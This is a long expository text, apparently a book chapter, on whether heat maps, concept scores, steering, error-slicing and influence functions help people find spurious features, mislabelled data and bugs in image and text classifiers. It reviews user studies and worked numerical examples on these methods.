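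These properties make the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the input. For example, a model might take a single pixel as its input. Its output rises from 0.5 when the pixel is black to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.4, then falls back to 0.5 at a brightness of 0.8. For a pixel of brightness 0.8, completeness requires a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though darkening the pixel slightly would change the output. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

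The theorem extends this to any test that uses only the feature's score to decide whether the model reacts to changes in the feature near a given input. Let H be the test's lowest hit rate over all models that react in some particular way, and F its highest false-alarm rate over all models that don't react. Then

H ≤ F

A person who flipped a coin instead of using the explanation would achieve H = F. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. It requires a fairly flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks.

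This is a worst-case result, and attributions may still be informative about the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested those too. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. But they tested single pixels and modest changes in brightness. A tag covers many pixels, and removing it is a much bigger change, so the experiment doesn't show that maps are useless for finding tags. Their advice to define the question precisely, then run the model repeatedly with the feature changed, is still sound.

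The direct test can also mislead, because erasing the tag leaves a patch that the network may never have seen, and the patch alone could change the prediction. The engineer can check for this by putting a meaningless patch of the same size on other X-rays. She should also edit a large random sample, for the same reason that four maps aren't enough. With these precautions, the test is a better way to answer her question about the tag than a heat map, and it takes little more work. Explanations are more useful when she has a long list of suspects to narrow down, or when the feature is hard to edit, like a chest drain that crosses half the picture.

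### Steering a model's internals

When a feature is hard to edit in the picture, researchers can change the model's internal activity instead. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied this method, which they call steering, in *From Attribution to Action*. They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who were using it to debug CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Only one of the eight had tried steering before.

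The tool in the study uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which decomposes a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. For each component, users saw a short description, example pictures that activate it strongly, and a score for its influence on the current prediction. A slider m then let them change its activity from a to

a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting m to −1 switches the component off, and 1 doubles its activity. The user then reruns the prediction and sees what has changed.

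In the first task, text written on a picture misled the model. In the second, the model tended to predict a lower-status job when the picture showed a woman instead of a man. Participants saw the correct labels throughout. In each task, they first inspected the scores and descriptions, and got the sliders only after they had formed a hypothesis or stopped making progress.

During inspection, the eight participants could only guess at causes. One, for example, said that the model had probably recognised the text. Once they had the sliders, all eight tested at least one possible cause by changing a component and watching the prediction, and six stated a hypothesis first. Seven switched off suspicious components, but only two strengthened helpful ones. One participant did both, cutting the model's confidence that a banana was a zebra from 72% to 11% and then raising its confidence in "banana"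 to 80%.

Participants' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. During inspection, the two who expressed strong trust said the explanations were plausible and consistent. After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded. This is an improvement because a plausible explanation can easily be wrong, as the caption experiment showed.

All eight participants corrected the errors in both tasks, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. But one participant fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without recognising what the problem was or which component caused it, so a corrected prediction is weak evidence that someone has understood the bug.

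Participants saw this danger too. Three warned that fixing one picture doesn't show that the change works on others, and one of them wanted proof across different datasets. Three worried that switching off one component could disturb others, because components may not be independent. One of these suggested showing a score for the whole model, so that users could weigh a local fix against any wider harm. Two feared that strong steering would make the model worse overall. Most participants also misunderstood the slider. Only one realised that it multiplies a component's activity, and several thought it changed the model's weights.

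Like the husky experiment ten years earlier, the study gave everyone the conditions in the same order. Participants inspected first and steered second, so practice may explain part of the change, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The bugs were also easy to see, and one participant asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out on their own". Because participants corrected every error, the tasks couldn't show whether steering makes people more successful.

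Steering also tests something slightly different from editing the picture. The engineer knows exactly what she has changed when she pastes a tag onto an X-ray, but when she switches off a component labeled "text", she relies on that description, and half of the participants found the descriptions confusing. If the prediction changes, the component matters for this X-ray, but she still has to check that it represents the tag and that the effect holds for other patients.

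## Discovering a spurious feature nobody has suspected

An engineer can test whether a model relies on a hospital tag in X-rays, by pasting the tag onto images or testing it as a concept, only if she already suspects the tag. Explanations would be most valuable if they gave her that idea. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people and concluded that none of the three main kinds of explanation helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. The participants' ratings are slightly more encouraging, because heat maps and concept scores did make blinded participants less keen on the defective model, though not enough for them to reject it.

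### The 200-person study

The participants were 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 people who knew the field well, 47 who knew it slightly and 52 who didn't know it at all. They judged dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some that relied on a planted feature. A randomly chosen group (the informed group) were told beforehand about possible spurious features, and the others (the blinded group) were not. Participants in both groups saw either one of the three kinds of explanation or predictions alone, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model.

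These are the median ratings, with the difference between the sound and the spurious model:

| Explanation | Blinded: sound | Blinded: spurious | Difference | Informed: sound | Informed: spurious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

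Only the participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint of the scale, a 2. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that participants rejected the spurious model only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores.

Blinded participants who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, so the predictions didn't reveal the defect. Blinded participants who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model one point lower than the sound one, the difference between leaning towards release and being undecided. They apparently picked up some sign of the defect, although they had no idea what to look for.

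Influence ranking, by contrast, made blinded participants more suspicious without helping them tell the models apart. They rated both models at 3, a point lower than the control group did. In a study without a sound model, influence ranking would have looked exactly as useful as heat maps.

The one apparent success is also ambiguous. Blinded TCAV users gave the spurious model a 3 and the other model a 4, while informed users gave them a 2 and a 3. The warning lowered both ratings by a point and left the gap unchanged, so it seems to have made users more willing to reject either model without making them better at telling the two apart. Informed users with heat maps also rated the models one point apart, but they rated both higher, giving the spurious one a 3.

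The informed control group preferred the spurious model, which is puzzling. Perhaps that model made fewer visible mistakes on the pictures they saw, since a planted feature makes its class easy to predict. The preference could also be due to chance. If chance can move a median by a point in the wrong direction, it might also explain the one-point gaps for SmoothGrad and TCAV.

### What a median of 3 can hide

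Suppose 100 engineers rate a model, and 51 give it a 3 while 49 give it a 1. The median is 3, and it would still be 3 if the 49 had given it a 5. In the first case nearly half of the engineers would have stopped the release, and in the second nearly half would have recommended it without hesitation. A hospital that employs one engineer needs to know how likely she is to reject the model, which is hard to tell from a median.

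Groups with the same median can also differ significantly on a test of means. Blinded SmoothGrad users and the blinded control group both had a median of 4 for the sound model, yet Adebayo and colleagues mark the SmoothGrad result as statistically significant. So heat maps may have changed opinions of the sound model as well, but the medians don't show in which direction.

Adebayo and colleagues counted a median rating of 2 as a rejection in their 2022 study, but they had found the same median unconvincing in 2020. By the 2022 standard, the 2020 participants succeeded with heat maps and without a warning. But the 2020 bug was easier to see, because a canyon or a highway filled the whole background.

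I think the 200-person study is good evidence that these explanations don't reliably lead blinded participants to reject a defective model, but weaker evidence that the explanations give them no information. We also can't tell from a rating whether anyone discovered the planted feature.

### Why discovery is harder than confirmation

An engineer who already suspects the tag knows which heat maps to open and where to look, but one who doesn't has to come across a tagged X-ray's heat map for the right class, notice that the tag is highlighted, and realise that it shouldn't affect the prediction.

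The engineer has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose that 5% of X-rays have a tag and she looks at the maps of 20 random ones. She has a 64% chance of seeing at least one tag. If she then has a 50% chance of noticing that it is highlighted, and a 50% chance of realising what this means, she will discover the problem only 16% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a person can fail most of the time without being especially bad at any single step.

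More tags wouldn't necessarily help. If every arthritis X-ray in the hospital has a tag, she will see the tags, but they will look like a normal part of an arthritis X-ray. Even if she notices that the map highlights a tag, she can't conclude from that alone that the network is flawed, because the maps of sound networks often highlight tags too.

The other two kinds of explanation also depend on her testing the tag as a concept or starting the influence ranking from a tagged X-ray, and she has no reason to do either. If a TCAV chart already has a bar labelled "hospital tag", whoever made the chart has identified the tag for her as a possible spurious feature.

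In the toy task by Cardozo and colleagues, even a perfect concept explanation helped only when the picture contained the planted stripe. Their classifier used the explanations to identify the defective networks every time with such pictures, but did no better than chance with others.

Some features don't have a separate location in an image. Even if a heat map highlights a blurred background, the viewer still has to work out that the blur is the reason for the model's prediction. Similarly, if the heat map highlights an object, the viewer has to work out whether its colour or its shape is the reason, because both occupy the same pixels.

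### People may not mind an irrelevant background

An auditor who sees what a model relies on still has to recognise it as a flaw. Müller and Klausing (2026) tested this last step with 59 people in *When more precision is worse*, mostly by making the evidence very easy to see.

Participants looked at photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated AI had labelled each scene as dangerous or not dangerous. To explain the decision, the experimenters showed five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five have the same background as the original photograph, that suggests the AI uses the background, because the backgrounds should vary if the AI ignores them.

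The experimenters varied four features independently. Three matter for danger: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they face and what they are doing. The background does not, because the photographs all came from one railway testing facility and the differences between backgrounds were superficial. Each feature either matched the original photograph in all five pictures or matched it in only two or three. Everyone rated 128 cases, scoring how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. These are the average ratings:

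| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People correctly preferred an AI that kept the relevant features constant, and distance made the biggest difference. A careful auditor should prefer an AI that varies the background, but participants' ratings very slightly favored a constant background, and the difference was not statistically significant.

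Participants sometimes gave higher ratings when the pictures pointed to a flaw. When the person's distance from the tracks varied across the five pictures, ratings were higher if the background stayed the same, even though this pattern suggests that the AI is using a shortcut, ignoring the distance and relying on the scenery. When distance, direction and action all stayed the same, the background made no difference to the ratings.

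For 40 of the 59 people, the ratings for same and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points, so the average doesn't come from two large groups with opposite views. Fourteen preferred the same background and only five preferred variation, although everyone had watched a video explaining that overly similar pictures raise doubts about how the AI will handle new situations.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people who were asked to judge what the AI had learned may have answered an easier question, whether each feature matters for danger. The background obviously doesn't, so they ignored it, even though its constant presence should have worried them. In a related earlier study by Müller, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants preferred pictures that matched the original precisely and didn't distinguish useful generalisations from wrong representations.

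The 2026 result has limits, since the participants were novices and no real AI was involved. They also rated how well the AI had done its job, which depends partly on whether its decision was right. A participant might have noticed the repeated background but left the rating alone because the decision still seemed correct. We therefore know that people didn't penalise the flaw, but not how many of them saw it. But the repetition would be much harder to see in real explanations, where the pictures might all come from the countryside, or all have been taken in sunny weather, without any scene appearing twice.

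### A simple grid of pictures does nearly as well

People might do better with a different kind of explanation, or with none. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) compared two modern explanation methods with a simple alternative, a grid of pictures sorted by the model's output.

Their pictures come from Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of imaginary animal out of blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has them moved outwards. The experimenters also correlated colour and block shape with the kind of animal. Colour was the subtler clue, because it was informative only when the position of the legs was ambiguous. In those pictures, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue.

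With drawn animals, experimenters can change one feature at a time and measure the effect on the network's predictions. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so Sixt and colleagues counted it as irrelevant.

The 240 participants all had a university degree and watched three short training videos. Each saw 50 pictures in one of three forms. The grid had five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. The second group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture that the network itself generates to show how the animal would have to change to get a different score. The third group saw automatically discovered concepts, presented as pictures with highlighted regions. Participants then marked five features as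 relevant or irrelevant to the model. After Sixt and colleagues removed careless or confused responses, 192 people remained. This is the percentage of correct answers:

| Feature | Relevant to the network? | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
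| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not significant. Counterfactuals made the colour bias much easier to find, but they also led more people to say wrongly that the model used the background. Averaged over the three relevant features, the hit rate was 91% with counterfactuals and 79% with the grid. For the two irrelevant features, the false alarm rates were 25% and 17%. The gap between hits and false alarms was therefore 66 points for counterfactuals and 62 for the grid, so the extra false alarms offset most of the extra hits.

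The background errors arose because the counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure the changes and found that the background shifted about a tenth as much as the colour. Some participants who saw the shift concluded that the background was relevant, while others decided it was too small to matter. Both interpretations were sensible, since participants had no guidance on how large a change had to be to count as relevant.

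People who used the concept explanations did worse than random guessing. They called the background relevant 81% of the time and the legs only 46% of the time. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and on its own, but the highlighting usually covered the whole animal. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output, so even people who read the explanations better could not have learned much from them. The method was automatic, so the result doesn't carry over to TCAV scores for concepts that a user has chosen well.

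Participants' written answers help explain why the colour bias was hard to find. Many reasoned that if colour mattered, all Stretchies would be one colour and all Peekies the other, so they ruled colour out because the grid contained blue animals of both kinds. Most of them missed the bias. Participants who considered whether a colour was more likely in one kind did better. All-or-nothing reasoning works for a planted tag that appears on every image of a class, so experiments with such tags probably overstate how well people would discover a real shortcut that has exceptions.

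The grid still leaves room for improvement, since only 49% of the 43 participants with usable data in a preliminary study recognised that colour was relevant. In a 30-person pilot reported in *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the pictures, 43% found a colour bias and 47% found a rotation bias.

Even these tasks are easier than discovery in practice, because the questionnaire named the five candidate features, whereas an auditor has no such list. The question about colour made participants consider it even if they hadn't before. Participants who found the bias might still not have rejected the model, because in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the undecided ratings in the 200-person study may have a similar explanation.

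### Practitioners begin with the mistakes

In these experiments, somebody else chose what people would see. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) let 18 machine-learning practitioners search for bugs themselves. In one-hour sessions, the practitioners took over a bird classifier from an imaginary intern and thought aloud as they decided whether it was ready for use.

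The researchers had planted several bugs by controlling which pictures went into the training and test sets. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, and no picture of any other bird did. Some test pictures of the woodpecker had no cactus, so the network made visible errors. Hooded mergansers appeared on water in every training and test picture. The network used the water to recognise them and got them right.

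The practitioners had an unusually rich set of tools. A confusion matrix showed how often the network mistook one species for another, for each pair of species, and clicking on a cell opened the pictures with their heat maps. Crowd workers had labelled the highlighted parts of the pictures, so practitioners could look up how often "cactus" or "water" appeared in predictions of a species. Another page listed what a bird expert would look for.

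On average, practitioners found 3.5 bugs along with a way to correct them, and the best found seven. But they nearly always began with the mistakes in the confusion matrix, and didn't think to look for bad reasons behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such a bug by luck, because the page that showed the errors also showed correct predictions for comparison. Others found one in the list of features for the whole dataset, where "water" or "branch" looked out of place in a bird classifier.

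Unlike individual heat maps, a list like that names the features and doesn't require the practitioner to choose the right picture. Five practitioners used the list together with their own knowledge to judge whether the model's features made sense. The drawback is that people have to label the highlighted parts, and the list can contain only what they have labelled.

Some errors of interpretation would make a hidden shortcut even harder to find. Several practitioners assumed that the heat map for a correct prediction must show legitimate features, and they judged the model's mistakes against those maps. Most predictions that rely on a spurious feature are correct, so this assumption leads people to treat evidence of the bug as normal. One participant decided after a few pictures that the model was biased towards colour, found more pictures that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for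 anything else.

Every participant had explanations, so we can't tell how many bugs the practitioners would have found from the errors and pictures alone. The average of 3.5 also leaves out three experienced people who found fewer than two bugs, and it includes failures that the researchers brought up after the free exploration. The study is more useful as a description of how people search. Starting with the mistakes is reasonable, but it draws people's attention away from a feature that causes no mistakes in the data at hand.

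### Grouping errors before explaining them

Software can help people who start with a model's errors by sorting those errors. A slice discovery algorithm looks for groups of similar examples, called slices, on which the model does badly. An auditor then looks at each slice and tries to describe what its examples have in common. The auditor doesn't have to guess which examples to open, as they would with heat maps.

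Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people's descriptions of a model's failures are correct. The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model detected everyday objects in photographs, and the researchers did not plant any bugs in it. Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis about each group, such as that the model misses broccoli on pizza. Some groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors.

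The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photographs in the group that fitted the description, out of 20 |
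|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. This is one of the more encouraging results for people looking for an unknown problem. It is also unusually well founded, because the study tested people's conclusions on other photographs instead of relying on how confident or satisfied they were.

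For the two algorithms, the number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis had almost no relation to whether it was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, only 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this comes from the way the algorithms pick their examples. Suppose a model detects 70% of stop signs in any weather, and it is tested on 1,000 photographs of stop signs, 200 of them taken in snow. It misses 60 of the signs in snow. An algorithm that looks for similar errors can show the user 20 of these misses together, and she will naturally conclude that snow is the problem. To see that it isn't, she would also need the 140 snowy photographs in which the model detected the sign.

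People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the algorithms. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. An audit team could use this disagreement by having several people write hypotheses independently and then testing each one on new examples.

An auditor can be right about where a model fails without knowing why. The model might miss broccoli on pizza because it learned to rely on a surrounding plate of vegetables, or because melted cheese covers the broccoli. Only the first would be a spurious feature. To tell the two apart, she needs to test directly, as she would for any other suspicion.

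### Tracing a group of errors to the training data

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, tried to trace a model's errors to its training data. Their method, InfEmbed, groups test examples influenced by the same training examples. It computes a short vector μ(z) for each test example z, such that the influence of a training example z′ on z is approximately μ(z′)ᵀμ(z). It then clusters the test examples by these vectors. For a group with low accuracy, it can list the "opponents", the training examples that most increased the model's errors on that group.

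Wang and colleagues tested this on the bone-age task with the tag, stripes and blur. They added one of these features to every training X-ray from the middle of puberty and left the test X-rays unchanged. A network that relied on the feature should fail on mid-puberty test images, which lack it. In all three cases, the group with the most serious errors consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the planted feature.

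The result for blur stands out because heat maps and concept scores had both failed to reveal it. Grouping errors can reveal a feature that has no location or name, as long as the network makes mistakes when the feature is missing.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it appears because every mid-puberty training image had the planted feature, so a method that simply picked mid-puberty images would also have picked the feature. The more useful clue is that images of the correct class made the errors worse, which should strike an auditor as strange. She would then have to compare the training and test images and notice that only the training images are blurred. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people can do this, and they acknowledge that the user has to work out which feature is responsible.

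### When there are no errors to group

In the bone-age experiment, the test images lacked the planted feature, as images from a new hospital might. But the engineer's test images come from the same hospital as the training data, so there may be no group of errors for an algorithm to find.

The mathematics of InfEmbed makes this limit easy to see. In a simplified version that considers only the last layer, two examples tend to end up in the same group when this product is large:

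(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

y marks the correct class, p contains the predicted probabilities, and x is the network's internal description of the example. Symbols with a prime refer to the other example. Suppose there are two classes and the network is 99% sure of the right answer on two arthritis X-rays. The first factor is then 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. If the network gives 90% to the wrong answer on both, the factor is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, about 8,000 times as large. The factor is therefore close to zero for confident correct predictions, whether the network based them on the joint or on the tag.

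Grouping works only if the test set contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Domino* (2022), which introduced one of the algorithms that Johnson and colleagues tested, defines the relevant group as the examples in which the feature and the label disagree. For the engineer, these are arthritic knees without a tag and healthy knees with one. If 5% of her 2,000 test X-rays are exceptions, the network's errors should be concentrated in those 100 images. If only 1% are, there are 20, fewer than the 25 that Wang and colleagues required before they examined a group. If every arthritic knee has a tag and no healthy one does, there are no exceptions to group.

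Benchmarks can make discovering an unsuspected spurious feature look easier than it is. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of land bird and water bird pictures, the background usually matches the type of bird. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces a newer grouping method, points out that this correlation does not hold in the official validation set. Researchers who use that set to choose between models therefore get information about the hidden error groups that an auditor would lack. The CB-SLICE experiments avoid this by drawing the validation pictures from the training data.

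The better tool depends on the data. Grouping errors works better when the available examples include a fair number that break the pattern, especially if the feature is something like blur that can't be marked on a heat map. Explanations of single predictions are still worth trying when the network makes no relevant errors, because a heat map can highlight a tag on an X-ray that the network classified correctly. But practitioners are least likely to look in this situation, and they have no mistakes from which to infer that the tag is a problem. Even a few hundred X-rays from another hospital could give the engineer errors to group, so she should try to get those before she studies more heat maps.

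### Letting software propose the suspects

More recent systems try to identify suspect features automatically. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes hypotheses about what a classifier relies on, tests them with experiments, and revises them based on the results. This combines the search for suspect features with the direct tests that work well for confirming them. But unlike the blinded human participants, the agent is told that its task is to reveal biases, and its instructions list kinds of bias to consider, including settings, demographic differences, lighting and spurious features. A person given the same list might also do better.

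*SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a method that needs no labels or defined task, and so does not depend on model errors. It examines models that match images with text, looking for things that are over-represented in the images a model retrieves. In a collection of face photographs, for example, it found a link between "smiling" and "good person". To check that such links came from the model and not from that collection, the researchers looked for them in a second set of faces. Of 15 associations large enough to compare, 14 went in the same direction in both sets.

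This removes the need to find the right picture by chance, and it names the feature. Somebody still has to decide which associations are flaws. Most people would see that a smile doesn't make someone good, but the railway experiment suggests they may be less critical of a background that happens to be there.

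## Finding mislabelled data and repairing a model

Wrong labels are easier to recognise than spurious features. A radiologist who sees an arthritic knee in an X-ray marked "healthy" doesn't need an explanation to know that the label is wrong. The hard part is choosing which of several thousand X-rays to open. Heat maps help little with this because they hardly change when a label is wrong. Influence functions can help by ranking the whole training set, so that the radiologist knows which X-rays to check first.

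### How influence functions rank examples

Koh and Liang estimate how much worse a model would do on a training example if that example were left out of training. A correctly labelled email usually resembles many others with the same label, so the model would still classify it correctly without training on it. But a mislabelled email has a different label from the emails it resembles, so the model's loss on it would rise sharply.

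They estimate the rise without retraining, in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient ∇L(z), which shows how the loss L on example z changes as each of the model's parameters changes.
2. Estimate how far the parameters would move if z were missing. With n training examples, this is about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). H, the matrix of second derivatives introduced earlier, reflects how strongly the training data hold the parameters in place.
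3. Multiply this movement by the gradient to get the rise in the loss on z itself:

(1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The T turns the gradient from a column into a row, so the result is a single number. This is the earlier influence formula with the training example in place of the test input, so it needs no test data. The checker starts with the examples that have the highest values.

For logistic regression with two labels, the formula becomes (1/n) q² xᵀH⁻¹x, where q is the probability that the model gives to the label other than the recorded one, and x is the list of the example's features. The factor xᵀH⁻¹x is large for unusual examples. If two emails are equally unusual, but q is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the first scores 0.81/0.01 = 81 times as high. Ranking by training loss, a simpler method, uses q but ignores how unusual the example is.

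### A test with a simulated checker

Koh and Liang tried this on 4,147 training emails, labelled as spam or not. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and trained a logistic regression on the words in the emails. They then checked the emails in order of influence, in order of loss, or at random, restoring each flipped label they reached. Across 40 repeats with different flips, ranking by influence repaired the data with fewer checks than the other two methods.

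But the experimenters simulated the checker instead of having people read the emails. They knew which labels they had flipped, so the simulated checker never missed a wrong label or changed a correct one. The experiment shows that the ranking puts wrong labels near the top, but not how many of them a person would correct.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and that half of the top 200 in the ranking are wrong. A perfect checker who goes through those 200 finds all 100 errors, compared with about 20 in a random 200. A real checker will miss some errors and may also "correct" labels that were right:

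| | Top 200 in the ranking | Random 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels present | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong labels found if the checker misses 29% | 71 | 14 |
| Correct labels spoiled if the checker changes 10% | 10 | 18 |
| Net improvement | 61 | −4 |

The 29% comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), in which one annotator checked the labels of benchmark pictures. On control pictures with known answers, the annotator missed 29% of the wrong labels but didn't reject any correct ones. The 10% is a hypothetical figure, used to illustrate how a random check could leave the data slightly worse than before.

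Correct labels may well be spoiled more often near the top of the ranking, because the correctly labelled examples there tend to be ambiguous. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, the training picture that their network classified with the least confidence contained both a dog and a fish. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise treats labelling errors as a product of the item, the annotator and the context, and criticises treating them as random.

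Random flips also make the ranking look better than it would in practice. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a different automatic score on random flips and on mistakes by human annotators. The chance that a wrong label ranked above a correct one was 0.993 to 0.995 for random flips, but 0.900 to 0.972 for human mistakes. With 900 correct labels, a chance of 0.995 means that an average of 4.5 of them rank above each wrong one, and a chance of 0.900 means that an average of 90 do.

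Systematic errors are even harder to find. If one clinic marked every mild case of arthritis as healthy, leaving out a single X-ray would hardly change the model, because it would learn the same mistake from the others. Adding up the influence of the whole group may not solve this. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the usual approximation can be inaccurate for large groups, and they propose a correction.

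The engineer's arthritis network relies on the hospital tag, so an arthritic knee without a tag will probably rank near the top of the list of suspected label errors even though its label is correct. If she changes that label, she removes one of the few examples that contradict the shortcut.

### Few studies with real people

Very few published studies compare how well people correct labels with and without explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey covered 15 studies that used explanations to debug language-processing models. Three of these deliberately introduced wrong labels, and all three used simulated participants.

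More recent work has concentrated on algorithms. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to correcting wrong labels than to detecting them. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) accounts for annotator mistakes, but only as an error rate in a formula. It found that a model improved even when the annotator relabelled randomly chosen examples. This is consistent with the table above if, as the paper assumes, the annotator is an expert who rarely changes a correct label to a wrong one.

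Explanations could also help people decide what the right label is. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) presents CINCER, a system that shows the annotator a suspicious example next to the training example that most supports the suspicion. The annotator can relabel either or both, which is sensible because the training example may be the mislabelled one.

An explanation might also lead people to accept the model's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), in which people labelled tweets with the help of a large language model. Only some of them saw the model's explanations. The explanations sometimes moved people's labels closer to the model's, yet participants still wanted them. Closer agreement is an improvement only where the model is right, so an experiment on label checking should count the correct labels that people spoil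 as well as the wrong ones they fix.

Zylberajch et al. (2021), in *HILDIF*, used influence functions to look for other bugs in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), a person checks whether each training example deserves its influence on a prediction. The system then adds copies of the most relevant examples with some words replaced by synonyms. This reduced the models' reliance on spurious patterns, but the result doesn't show how well people correct labels.

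### Editing the words a classifier uses

The evidence on repair in general is better, because several experiments had real people change a model and then measured the result. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages, another 1,185 were available, and each person had 30 minutes.

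The 37 people in the control group could only label more messages. The other 40 could also see which words had led to each prediction, and could add words, remove them or change their importance by dragging a bar. The program estimated the probability of word w in class c as

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words)

F is how often the word occurs in the labelled messages of that class, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Users change a word's p by dragging its bar. Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and one of them, "goalie", occurs once. Its probability is 2/100, or 2%. If a user raises p for "goalie" to 9 and leaves the other words at 1, its probability becomes 10/108, or about 9%.

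These are the average results. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| | Labels only | Explanations and word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The advantage for explanations, 0.85 against 0.77, depends on the control group's program being limited to ten words, which it chose automatically. People who could edit the list ended up with about 36. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results with all the words, the control group scored higher. Labelling many messages was therefore the better strategy for anyone with enough time and messages.

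People who saw explanations were more efficient. After the same number of actions, their classifiers were at least as good as the control group's, with either set of words. We can't tell how much the explanations contributed, because the control group could neither see explanations nor edit words. A third group that could edit words without seeing explanations would have separated the two effects.

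### Switching off parts of a network

The hockey program was simple enough for users to adjust directly. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) extended the idea to neural networks that classify text. Each network had 30 internal features that responded to certain short phrases. For each feature, ten crowd workers saw a word cloud of those phrases and chose the class it suggested, or "it could be either". If the majority didn't choose the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the last layer.

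One network guessed from short biographies whether a person was a surgeon or a nurse, and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Another sorted texts into Christianity and atheism, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, and relied partly on the names of people who had written in the newsgroups. The researchers trained three networks for each task, and these are the averages:

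| Task and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: gender gap in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse: gender gap in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Christianity or atheism: F1 on newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Christianity or atheism: F1 on other web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The second network got slightly worse on texts like those it had learned from and clearly better on new ones, as we would expect after removing a spurious feature. Based on the workers' answers, about 11 of the 30 features had been switched off in the first task and 14 in the second.

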